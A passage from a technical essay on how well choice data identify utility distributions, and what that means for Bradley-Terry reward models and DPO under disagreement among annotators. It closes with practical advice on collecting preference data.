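| Pairs and best-of-three choices, groups of unequal but known size | 3 | Negligible set | Tang |
| Complete rankings | 4 | None | Zhao and colleagues |

Identifying more groups requires more alternatives. Zhao and colleagues prove that even complete rankings don't always identify k Plackett-Luce groups when there are 2k − 1 or fewer alternatives. They apply this to a well-known analysis of an Irish election, in which Claire Gormley and Brendan Murphy divided voters into four blocs using rankings of five candidates. Identifying four blocs in every case would require at least eight candidates, so a different set of blocs might fit the ballots equally well.

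The assumed number of groups therefore plays the same role as normality in a Thurstonian model. Tang cites a result by Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train that mixtures of logit models can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired. With enough groups, a mixture can approximate either of Fishburn's populations this closely, and the choices cannot determine which one is correct.

### Checks on the fit and what they miss

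Before testing normality, an analyst can test whether any stable utilities explain the choices. Falmagne proved that a random utility model fits the choice probabilities if and only if none of the shares calculated with his formula is negative. If 40 percent of people choose 2 over 3 but 45 percent choose 2 from all three, the order 1, 2, 3 would need a probability of −5 percent, which is impossible under any distribution of utilities. In real data, small negative values can arise by chance. *An alternative approach for nonparametric analysis of random utility models* (Turansick, 2025) revisits the statistical test that Yuichi Kitamura and Jörg Stoye proposed for this problem in 2018.

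Normality adds further restrictions. With four alternatives, pairs and triplets provide 14 independent proportions for eight unknowns, which leaves six restrictions. Four are the spare restrictions, one in each triplet, that the mean differences must add up. The other two are that the spreads shared by different triplets must be consistent across them. With ten alternatives there are 232 restrictions, including 120 spare restrictions.

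The spare restriction can miss skewed noise almost completely. Applied to the Gumbel column above, the recovery procedure returns angles of 69.6, 60.5 and 50.0 degrees, and the mean differences add up to within 0.2 percent. But when the result is expressed as independent utilities, alternative 3 has about 2.3 times the variance of alternative 1, although the true variances are equal. The procedure fits the weakest alternative's unexpected wins by giving it a larger variance. Skewed noise is therefore another possible explanation when unpopular alternatives appear to have large variances.

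Nor can the spare restriction detect the two groups with opposite tastes, because it doesn't limit the best-of-three shares when all pairs split evenly.

With a fourth alternative, checking whether the triplets agree can reveal these groups. Suppose that the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1 in one group and 1, 2, 4 and 8 in the other. The triplets 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 together give a ratio of s_24 to s_12 of 1.25, but the triplet 1, 2, 4 gives 1.38. By the rough standard errors used earlier for planning, this gap would be two standard errors wide with about 2,500 rankings of each triplet. For a single logit population with weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, the two ratios are 1.39 and 1.37, and detecting the difference would take more than 100,000 rankings of each triplet.

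Triplet choices can also fit the normal model perfectly when the population isn't normal. Suppose people split evenly on every pair of four alternatives and into thirds on every triplet, but 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent of them choose the four alternatives from the full set. None of Falmagne's shares is negative, so such a population can exist. The only Thurstonian model that fits the pairs and triplets has equal means and equal spreads, and it predicts 25 percent for each alternative. With 1,000 choices from the full set, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the observed shares would clearly contradict the model.

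To run this check, the analyst estimates the model from pairs and triplets and then predicts choices from larger sets. Setting aside some answers to the same triplets would be a weaker test, because a model can match the shares in those triplets and still fail for larger sets. A failed prediction doesn't prove that the utilities aren't normal, because people may skim a long list, or an added alternative may change how they see the others. Similarly, the spare restriction can fail even if the utilities are normal, because the third alternative may affect the utilities of the other two.

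A model can correctly predict the choices from every set of alternatives and still get the distribution of rankings wrong. In an example from Yellott's 1980 paper, choices split evenly within every subset of four alternatives, but twelve of the 24 possible rankings are more common than the other twelve. A Thurstonian model fits all the choices but gives every ranking the same probability. Detecting the error requires rankings of all four alternatives, or answers from the same person to different questions.

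The altered version of Model A, in which everyone who prefers 2 to 1 has utilities ten times as large, passes every check on choices and rankings. Graded answers would reveal the alteration if the boundary between "slightly better" and "much better" is the same utility difference for everyone. If that boundary is 1 unit, 30.9 percent find alternative 1 much better and 27.4 percent find alternative 2 much better. The formula for graded answers then gives a spread of 1 from the first share and 10 from the second, so no normal distribution with that boundary fits.

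## What this means for reward models trained on human comparisons

A reward model gives each response to a prompt a single score, even if people disagree about the response. Most developers fit the scores to anonymous pairwise comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, which has no parameter for disagreement. Disagreement still affects the scores, and it can reverse which of two responses scores higher.

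### What a Bradley-Terry fit recovers

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study comparison records without first assuming a model of how people choose. Each record contains a prompt, a winning response and a losing response. Even with unlimited records, the only thing about preferences that the records can show is how often each response beats another for a given prompt. Bradley-Terry training fits scores to these win rates. If some set of scores reproduces the rates exactly, training finds it, up to a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. Otherwise, training finds the closest approximation, giving more weight to pairs that are compared more often.

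A close fit to pairwise comparisons is weak evidence that a reward model describes the population correctly. Models A and B both have pair shares of 69.1, 69.1 and 84.1 percent. If all pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry scores are 0.82, 0 and −0.82, and the fitted shares of 69.5, 69.5 and 83.8 percent are within half a percentage point of the true ones. But the logit formula with these scores implies that alternative 3 is the favourite of 11.8 percent of people, while the true figure is 9.7 percent in Model A and 1.2 percent in Model B.

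Developers can also build data that fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model fits whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt are drawn independently from two separate sources, such as a good and a bad generator. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the winning source to its probability under the losing source. The model fits because of how the dataset was built, so the fit is not evidence that people agree.

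### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what happens to the scores when the data omit something that influenced the answers, which they call hidden context. It can be the annotator's identity, the standard the annotator applied or a momentary error. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, although it matters greatly to the minority who need it.

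They prove that Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by their Borda count, a measure named after a voting rule. The Borda count of a response is its average probability of winning against the other responses to the same prompt, with a comparison against itself counted as one half. The result assumes that all pairs are equally common in the data. To see why it holds, write u_a for the score of response a and L(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) for the logistic curve. At the best fit, the observed and predicted win rates of each response have the same average:

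average over b of P(a over b) = average over b of L(u_a − u_b).

The left side is the Borda count. The right side rises with u_a, so the response with the higher Borda count also has the higher score.

In a Thurstonian population, the Borda order can differ from the order of the means. Suppose three responses have independent utilities with means 1, 0.8 and 0 and standard deviations 2, 0.5 and 0.5. Response 1 has the highest mean and wins 54 percent of comparisons with response 2 and 69 percent with response 3. But response 2 wins 87 percent of comparisons with response 3. Excluding self-comparisons, response 2 has an average win rate of 67 percent and response 1 only 61 percent, so the reward model scores response 2 highest. People disagree so much about response 1 that it often loses even to response 3, which has the lowest mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such reversals are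 possible even when the majority prefers the response with the higher mean in every pair. They also prove that the scores and the means give the same order if the deviations from the mean are independent and have the same well-behaved distribution for every response, as in Case V.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the Borda result to direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The reward is implicit in how much more likely the trained model is to give a response than the starting model was:

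reward of y = β · log(new probability of y / old probability of y).

β controls how far the trained model may move from the starting model. With many comparisons, the implicit rewards rank responses by their Borda count, with the average taken over the responses that developers sampled for comparison. The ranking therefore depends on how developers sampled those responses, however much data there is.

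In one example, two equally large groups rate three responses. The first group's rewards are 6, 1 and 4, and the second group's are 3, 9 and 4. Response 2 has the highest average reward and beats response 1, but only in 50.2 percent of comparisons. Against response 3, response 1 wins 57 percent of comparisons and response 2 wins 52 percent. DPO ranks response 2 first if response 3 makes up 2 percent of the sampled responses, but ranks response 1 first if response 3 makes up 4 percent.

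Shirali and colleagues also looked for this sensitivity in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated rewards for the answer options from the choices of different groups, then varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. The Borda order changed for 306 questions, and the top option changed for 136. In half the cases, moving less than 23 percent of the sampling probability between options was enough. These figures come from simulated comparisons and depend on the choice model used to estimate the rewards.

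DPO can reverse the ranking by average reward even when win rates are nearly even. In another example, one group wants long summaries, a second wants short ones and a third slightly prefers a medium length. The average reward is 1.33 for long and short summaries and 1 for medium ones, but DPO prefers medium. Based on the example's numbers, medium beats either alternative in only 50.3 percent of comparisons.

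### Why anonymous answers do not reveal the average reward

In the earlier example, a 60 percent majority weakly prefers one response and the minority strongly prefers the other, which shows that choices need not reveal which response has the higher mean utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of the means from anonymous comparisons. Their theorem assumes that each person always picks the response with the higher utility. Random errors might help, because people with strong preferences would then answer more consistently than people with weak ones.

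Shirali and colleagues prove that how often people choose each response doesn't, in general, determine which response has the higher average reward. Suppose each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model. In one population, 60 percent prefer A to B by 2 units of reward and 40 percent prefer B by 2. In another, 60 percent prefer A by 3.19 and 40 percent prefer B by 10. Both populations choose A in 57.6 percent of comparisons, but the average reward is 0.4 higher for A in the first and 2.1 higher for B in the second. The theorem covers every continuous relation between reward difference and choice probability, as long as there are at least two responses and two types of user.

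Pairwise choices identify the order of the mean utilities in a Thurstonian model. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows lopsided populations that the normal distribution excludes. A developer who relies on normality to rank responses by average utility is therefore assuming that no minority cares much more than the majority.

Maximising the average reward is also only one possible aim. Shirali and colleagues argue for it from the fact that choices don't determine the zero point of each group's rewards. If all of one group's rewards rise by 5, its choices stay the same, so a rule for combining the groups' rewards should still rank the options the same way. Maximising the reward of the worst-off group fails this test, because the shift can change which group is worst off. Under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards pass, and weighting each person equally gives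 the average.

This argument doesn't settle what unit to measure utility in. In the Bradley-Terry model, the size of a person's random errors sets the unit, so a group that answers more consistently counts as having stronger preferences, even though it may only have read the responses more carefully. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question and mention that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

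The Borda count limits the influence of extreme utilities. That hurts the students who need the grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda voting also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. *The Sign Estimator* argues that the standard fit can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little, and proposes an alternative.

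### What a second answer from the same person adds

Anonymous data also don't determine how much reward differences vary between people. Shirali and colleagues prove this for M-estimators, a class that includes most practical learning methods. Their proposed remedy is to record pairs of answers from the same annotator and train a second model to predict both answers together. Let J be the predicted probability that a person would choose the second response both times if asked the same question twice, and p the share who choose it once. The variance of the reward difference is then approximately

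(J − p²) / (slope of L at the average reward difference)².

The numerator measures how much choice probabilities vary between people, and the denominator converts this into units of reward.

Repeated comparisons determine the spreads here because the random errors are equally large in every comparison and so provide a common unit, much as a common threshold does for ties. They would not determine the spreads if the errors were unrestricted. The formula is reliable only when disagreement is mild. If half of people prefer one response by 1 unit and half prefer the other by 1 unit, the true variance is 1 and the formula gives 0.85. If each half prefers its response by 3 units, the true variance is 9 and the formula gives 3.3.

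If developers know every annotator's type, they can recover the average reward exactly. Suppose one person of each type answers every question. A person with reward difference Δ chooses the second response with odds L(Δ)/L(−Δ) = e^Δ. The probability that everyone chooses the second response, divided by the probability that everyone chooses the first, is the product of these odds. Its logarithm is the sum of the reward differences, and dividing by the number of people gives the average. Shirali and colleagues use this result in a version of DPO that trains only on unanimous answers.

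This method uses very little of the data when there are many types. With ten types, each equally likely to choose either response, only one question in 512 gets a unanimous answer. But Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any direct training loss of this kind must ignore the other questions to reach the right result with unlimited data. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores avoids this waste, but takes more computing and memory.

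They tested the unanimous method on prompts and responses from a real dataset, with three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium texts. The trained reward model agreed with the average reward in 93.9 percent of test cases, compared with 89.6 percent for ordinary training on anonymous answers. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4 to 71.7 percent. To create the training data, they drew answers to each question until all three types agreed, so the comparison doesn't measure what is lost by discarding real disagreements.

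### Hidden groups and choices among three responses

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) reach a similar conclusion to Cherapanamjeri and colleagues in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. If each person answers only once, choices between two responses can't identify the distribution of preferences, but choices among three can. They call these choices "ternary", meaning that there are three responses, not two responses and a tie option.

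In the model, each response has known features, such as relevance and style, and each person has a list of weights w for them. The reward is the weighted sum of the features, and adding independent Gumbel noise to the rewards produces logit choices. The distribution of w in the population is unknown. In the counterexample for pairs, half of people have weights w and half have the opposite weights −w, so the population splits evenly on every pair, whatever w is.

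The same symmetry shows what pairs do reveal in this model. If two responses differ in their features by d, the share choosing the first is the average of L(w·d). Because L(−t) = 1 − L(t), a person with weights w and one with −w always cancel out. Adding or removing such opposites in matching numbers therefore affects only how far the shares lie from one half, in the same way as adding or removing people with no preferences at all. Pairs can't detect an exchange of one balanced group for another, but they do determine the average weights. For a small difference d, the share is approximately

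1/2 + (average of w)·d/4.

If developers know the features and can compare nearly identical responses, anonymous pairwise comparisons reveal the average reward. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Shirali and colleagues, which assumes no features. But when responses are nearly identical, choices split almost evenly. With an average reward difference of 0.1, 52.5 percent of answers favor the response with the higher average reward, and it takes about 1,600 answers for that share to be two standard errors above 50 percent.

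Choices among three also reveal how strongly such opposites disagree, as in the earlier example of two logit groups with opposite tastes.

The general theorem comes from a 2012 paper by Jeremy Fox and colleagues on the logit model with varying weights. It requires the following:

- The moments of the distribution of w don't grow too fast. Normal and uniform distributions satisfy this condition.
- The features vary over a continuous range around zero.
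- The prompts and responses that people see are independent of their weights.
- Each choice is among at least three responses.

The theorem allows w to have any distribution that meets these conditions, while a Thurstonian model requires normal utilities. But the theorem assumes known features, linear rewards and Gumbel noise of a fixed size. A Thurstonian model needs no features and has a free covariance for every pair of alternatives. Best-of-three choices alone don't identify a Thurstonian model with three alternatives, but they are enough to identify the distribution of w because varying the features produces many related choice problems.

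Chidambaram and colleagues also show that a person's pairwise choice probabilities determine their weights if the comparisons vary enough. This requires at least as many different comparisons per person as there are weights, which is impractical for a reward model with thousands of features.

Their training method alternates between estimating how likely each annotator is to belong to each group and training one language model per group. They tested it on simulated people who each gave one answer and had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. For the two opposite personalities, accuracy was 58.4 percent each with choices among three, compared with 51.5 and 55.0 percent with pairs. For the third, it was 63.4 percent with choices among three and 65.1 percent with pairs. Models trained with the true group labels and more data reached 71 to 77 percent. Choices among three improved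 accuracy for the opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but it remained below that of the models trained with labels.

### Reward models with a mean and a variance for each response

Some reward models already represent disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a neural network to give each response a mean and a variance instead of a single score. The predicted share choosing a over b is

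Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/√(σ_a² + σ_b²)).

This is Thurstone's Case III, in which the utilities are independent. *Utility Engineering* (2025) uses the same formula to describe a language model's own choices between pairs of outcomes. Both applications fit the means and variances to pairwise choices, which raises the question of what identifies the variances.

For a prompt with two responses, the data give one pair score for two unknowns. With five or more responses and every pair compared, there are more scores than unknowns, but steadily rising variances can still be almost impossible to detect. In a neural network, most of the information comes from features shared by responses to different prompts. Suppose that 84 percent of people choose an accurate response over an inaccurate one of the same length, which is a pair score of 1, and that people split evenly between responses that differ only in length.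 Now suppose the accurate response is also longer, and its share falls to 69 percent, a pair score of 0.5. If the effects of accuracy and length add up, the mean difference is unchanged, so the spread must have doubled because people disagree about length.

This reasoning holds whenever the feature weights are normally distributed. If w has mean m and covariance matrix V, the pair score for a feature difference d is m·d/√(d′Vd). When m is not zero, V has full rank and d can take every value in an open set, only one combination of m and V fits these scores, up to scale. The impossibility theorem for pairs doesn't apply, because the features link the spreads of different pairs. But people might also care less about accuracy in long responses, and this would appear in the model as disagreement about length.

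Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their models on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. Annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The measure r² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between responses' mean scores, rather than from variation within each response. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower r² for the combined data therefore revealed that it mixed two standards, although the training data didn't record which standard applied.

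They then used the variances to avoid jailbreaks, prompts designed to obtain harmful responses. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25.1 percent of these prompts. The mean and variance model did so for 30.5 percent when they ranked responses by the mean, and for 20.3 percent when they ranked them by a very low quantile of the distribution, which penalises high variance. Another version, which assigns each response probabilities over several utility values, reached 13.4 percent with such a quantile. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.4 and 66.2 percent respectively for the two low-quantile rankings, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary model. The variances were useful, but this doesn't show that they measure disagreement between people, because different standards, different annotators and random errors all increase them.

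The independence assumption can also mispredict choices between similar responses. Suppose two nearly identical responses divide people strongly. Their utilities each have a standard deviation of 2, the correlation between them is 0.99, and one has a mean 0.2 higher. Then 76 percent of people choose the response with the higher mean. With the same variances but independent utilities, the formula gives 53 percent. The model would need a covariance to fit both this pair and the disagreement over other pairs.

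The language model in *Utility Engineering* can compare any two outcomes, so the outcomes don't fall into separate groups as responses to different prompts do. The variances describe the choices of one system rather than disagreement among people. The paper treats the overall fit as a measure of how coherent the preferences are. A good fit supports the claim that they are coherent, but not the assumption that the utilities are independent.

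### Every prompt has its own zero point and scale

The identifiability theorem for triplets assumes that every three alternatives appear together in some question. Meeting this condition for a reward model would require questions that mix responses to different prompts, but annotators normally compare only responses to the same prompt. In HH-RLHF, each record has two candidate replies, so if a conversation occurs only once, the observed share of annotators preferring the first reply is zero or 100 percent. A reward model can then estimate the true share only by assuming that similar prompts and responses have similar scores.

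Collecting more responses per prompt would not let us compare utility scales across prompts, because doubling everyone's utilities for the responses to one prompt changes no choice within any prompt. The same problem arises with triplets that share no pair.

If the same people answer questions on two prompts, and their utilities are normally distributed and stable, their joint answers determine the correlation between the two utility differences. They don't determine which difference is larger, because doubling everyone's utilities on one prompt leaves their answers unchanged. To compare the sizes, the analyst needs a common unit, such as random errors of equal size, a common threshold for ties, or features with the same weights across prompts. Even then, the zero point for each prompt remains undetermined, but choices within a prompt don't depend on it.

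The correlation between people's preferences on different prompts is usually enough for personalisation. Suppose two prompts each have a formal and a casual response, people split evenly on both pairs, and the strength of their preference for the formal response has a correlation of 0.6 between the prompts. Someone who chose the formal response to the first prompt then has a 70 percent chance of choosing it for the second. A reward model trained on anonymous answers predicts 50 percent for everyone.

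Whether a dataset can support such predictions depends on what its records contain. Each HH-RLHF record used by Siththaranjan and colleagues contains a conversation, two replies and a label showing which was preferred. Training on these records uses neither annotator identities nor choices among three replies. The Chatbot Arena votes allow ties but still compare only two responses at a time. The Pew survey questions offer several options, such as four for a question on electric vehicles, and the respondents' political leanings are known. But choices among four fixed options, without pairwise comparisons, don't identify a Thurstonian model.

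For other datasets, the important details are whether a pseudonymous number links each annotator's answers and whether the records include all the responses the annotator saw. Processing can destroy this information. For example, a ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a developer who stores them as six separate records can no longer tell that they came from the same person.

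### When the covariance matters

A developer who only wants to predict pairwise win rates doesn't need the covariance matrix, which would add parameters without improving the predictions. Models A and B, for example, predict the same win rates. The Borda count is also a sensible target for finding the response most likely to beat a randomly chosen competitor. For Bradley-Terry training, Pukdee and colleagues find that accuracy depends on the margins between responses and on how well the comparisons connect the responses.

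The covariance matters more when an application offers several responses. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues measure the value of a set by the utility of the best alternative in it. For two responses with equal means, the average of this value is

mean + 0.399 · s_ij.

In the example of the thousand people, the first two answers were similar, and s_12 was 0.45 times s_13. Showing the first and third answers therefore adds more than twice as much value as showing the first two. A Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score, so its scores can't be used to choose between the two pairs.

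A single model that serves everyone can nearly eliminate the responses a minority prefers. If people split 69 to 31 between two responses, the reward difference is 0.81. DPO then multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the majority's response over the minority's by about 2.2 when β = 1, and by about 3,200 when β = 0.1. A covariance matrix can show that the same people are in the minority on many prompts, in which case a separate model or a personal setting could serve them. It can't show how much they lose, because choices don't put different people's utilities on a common scale.

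Estimating a separate covariance for every pair of alternatives would take far too many answers, so a practical model would let the weights on a limited number of features vary between people. This makes personalisation feasible, but the result depends on which features are used and on the assumption that their effects add up.

### How to decide which answers to collect

1. **Decide what the model must predict.** For pairwise win rates, collect anonymous pairs. Sample the responses in the proportions that matter for the application, because the Bradley-Terry ranking depends on them, and make sure that the comparisons connect all the responses.
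2. **Link answers if users differ in ways that matter.** Give each annotator a pseudonymous number and have them answer questions on several prompts. A small set of prompts that everyone answers makes it easier to estimate correlations.
3. **Ask for rankings of three if each person can answer only once.** Complete rankings also reduce sampling error compared with separate pairs and best-of-three choices. Store each ranking as one record.
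4. **Repeat some questions and allow people not to choose.** If many people have no preference, ask a clearer question. If the same people keep disagreeing, consider personalisation. If individuals often change their answers, treat more of the disagreement as noise.
5. **Measure strength separately if it matters.** To weigh a strong minority against a weak majority, ask for graded answers or other evidence of what is at stake, and state how the scale makes people comparable.
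6. **Keep some choices from larger sets for testing.** If the model fits the pairs and triplets but fails on these choices, don't use its covariances to select sets of responses.
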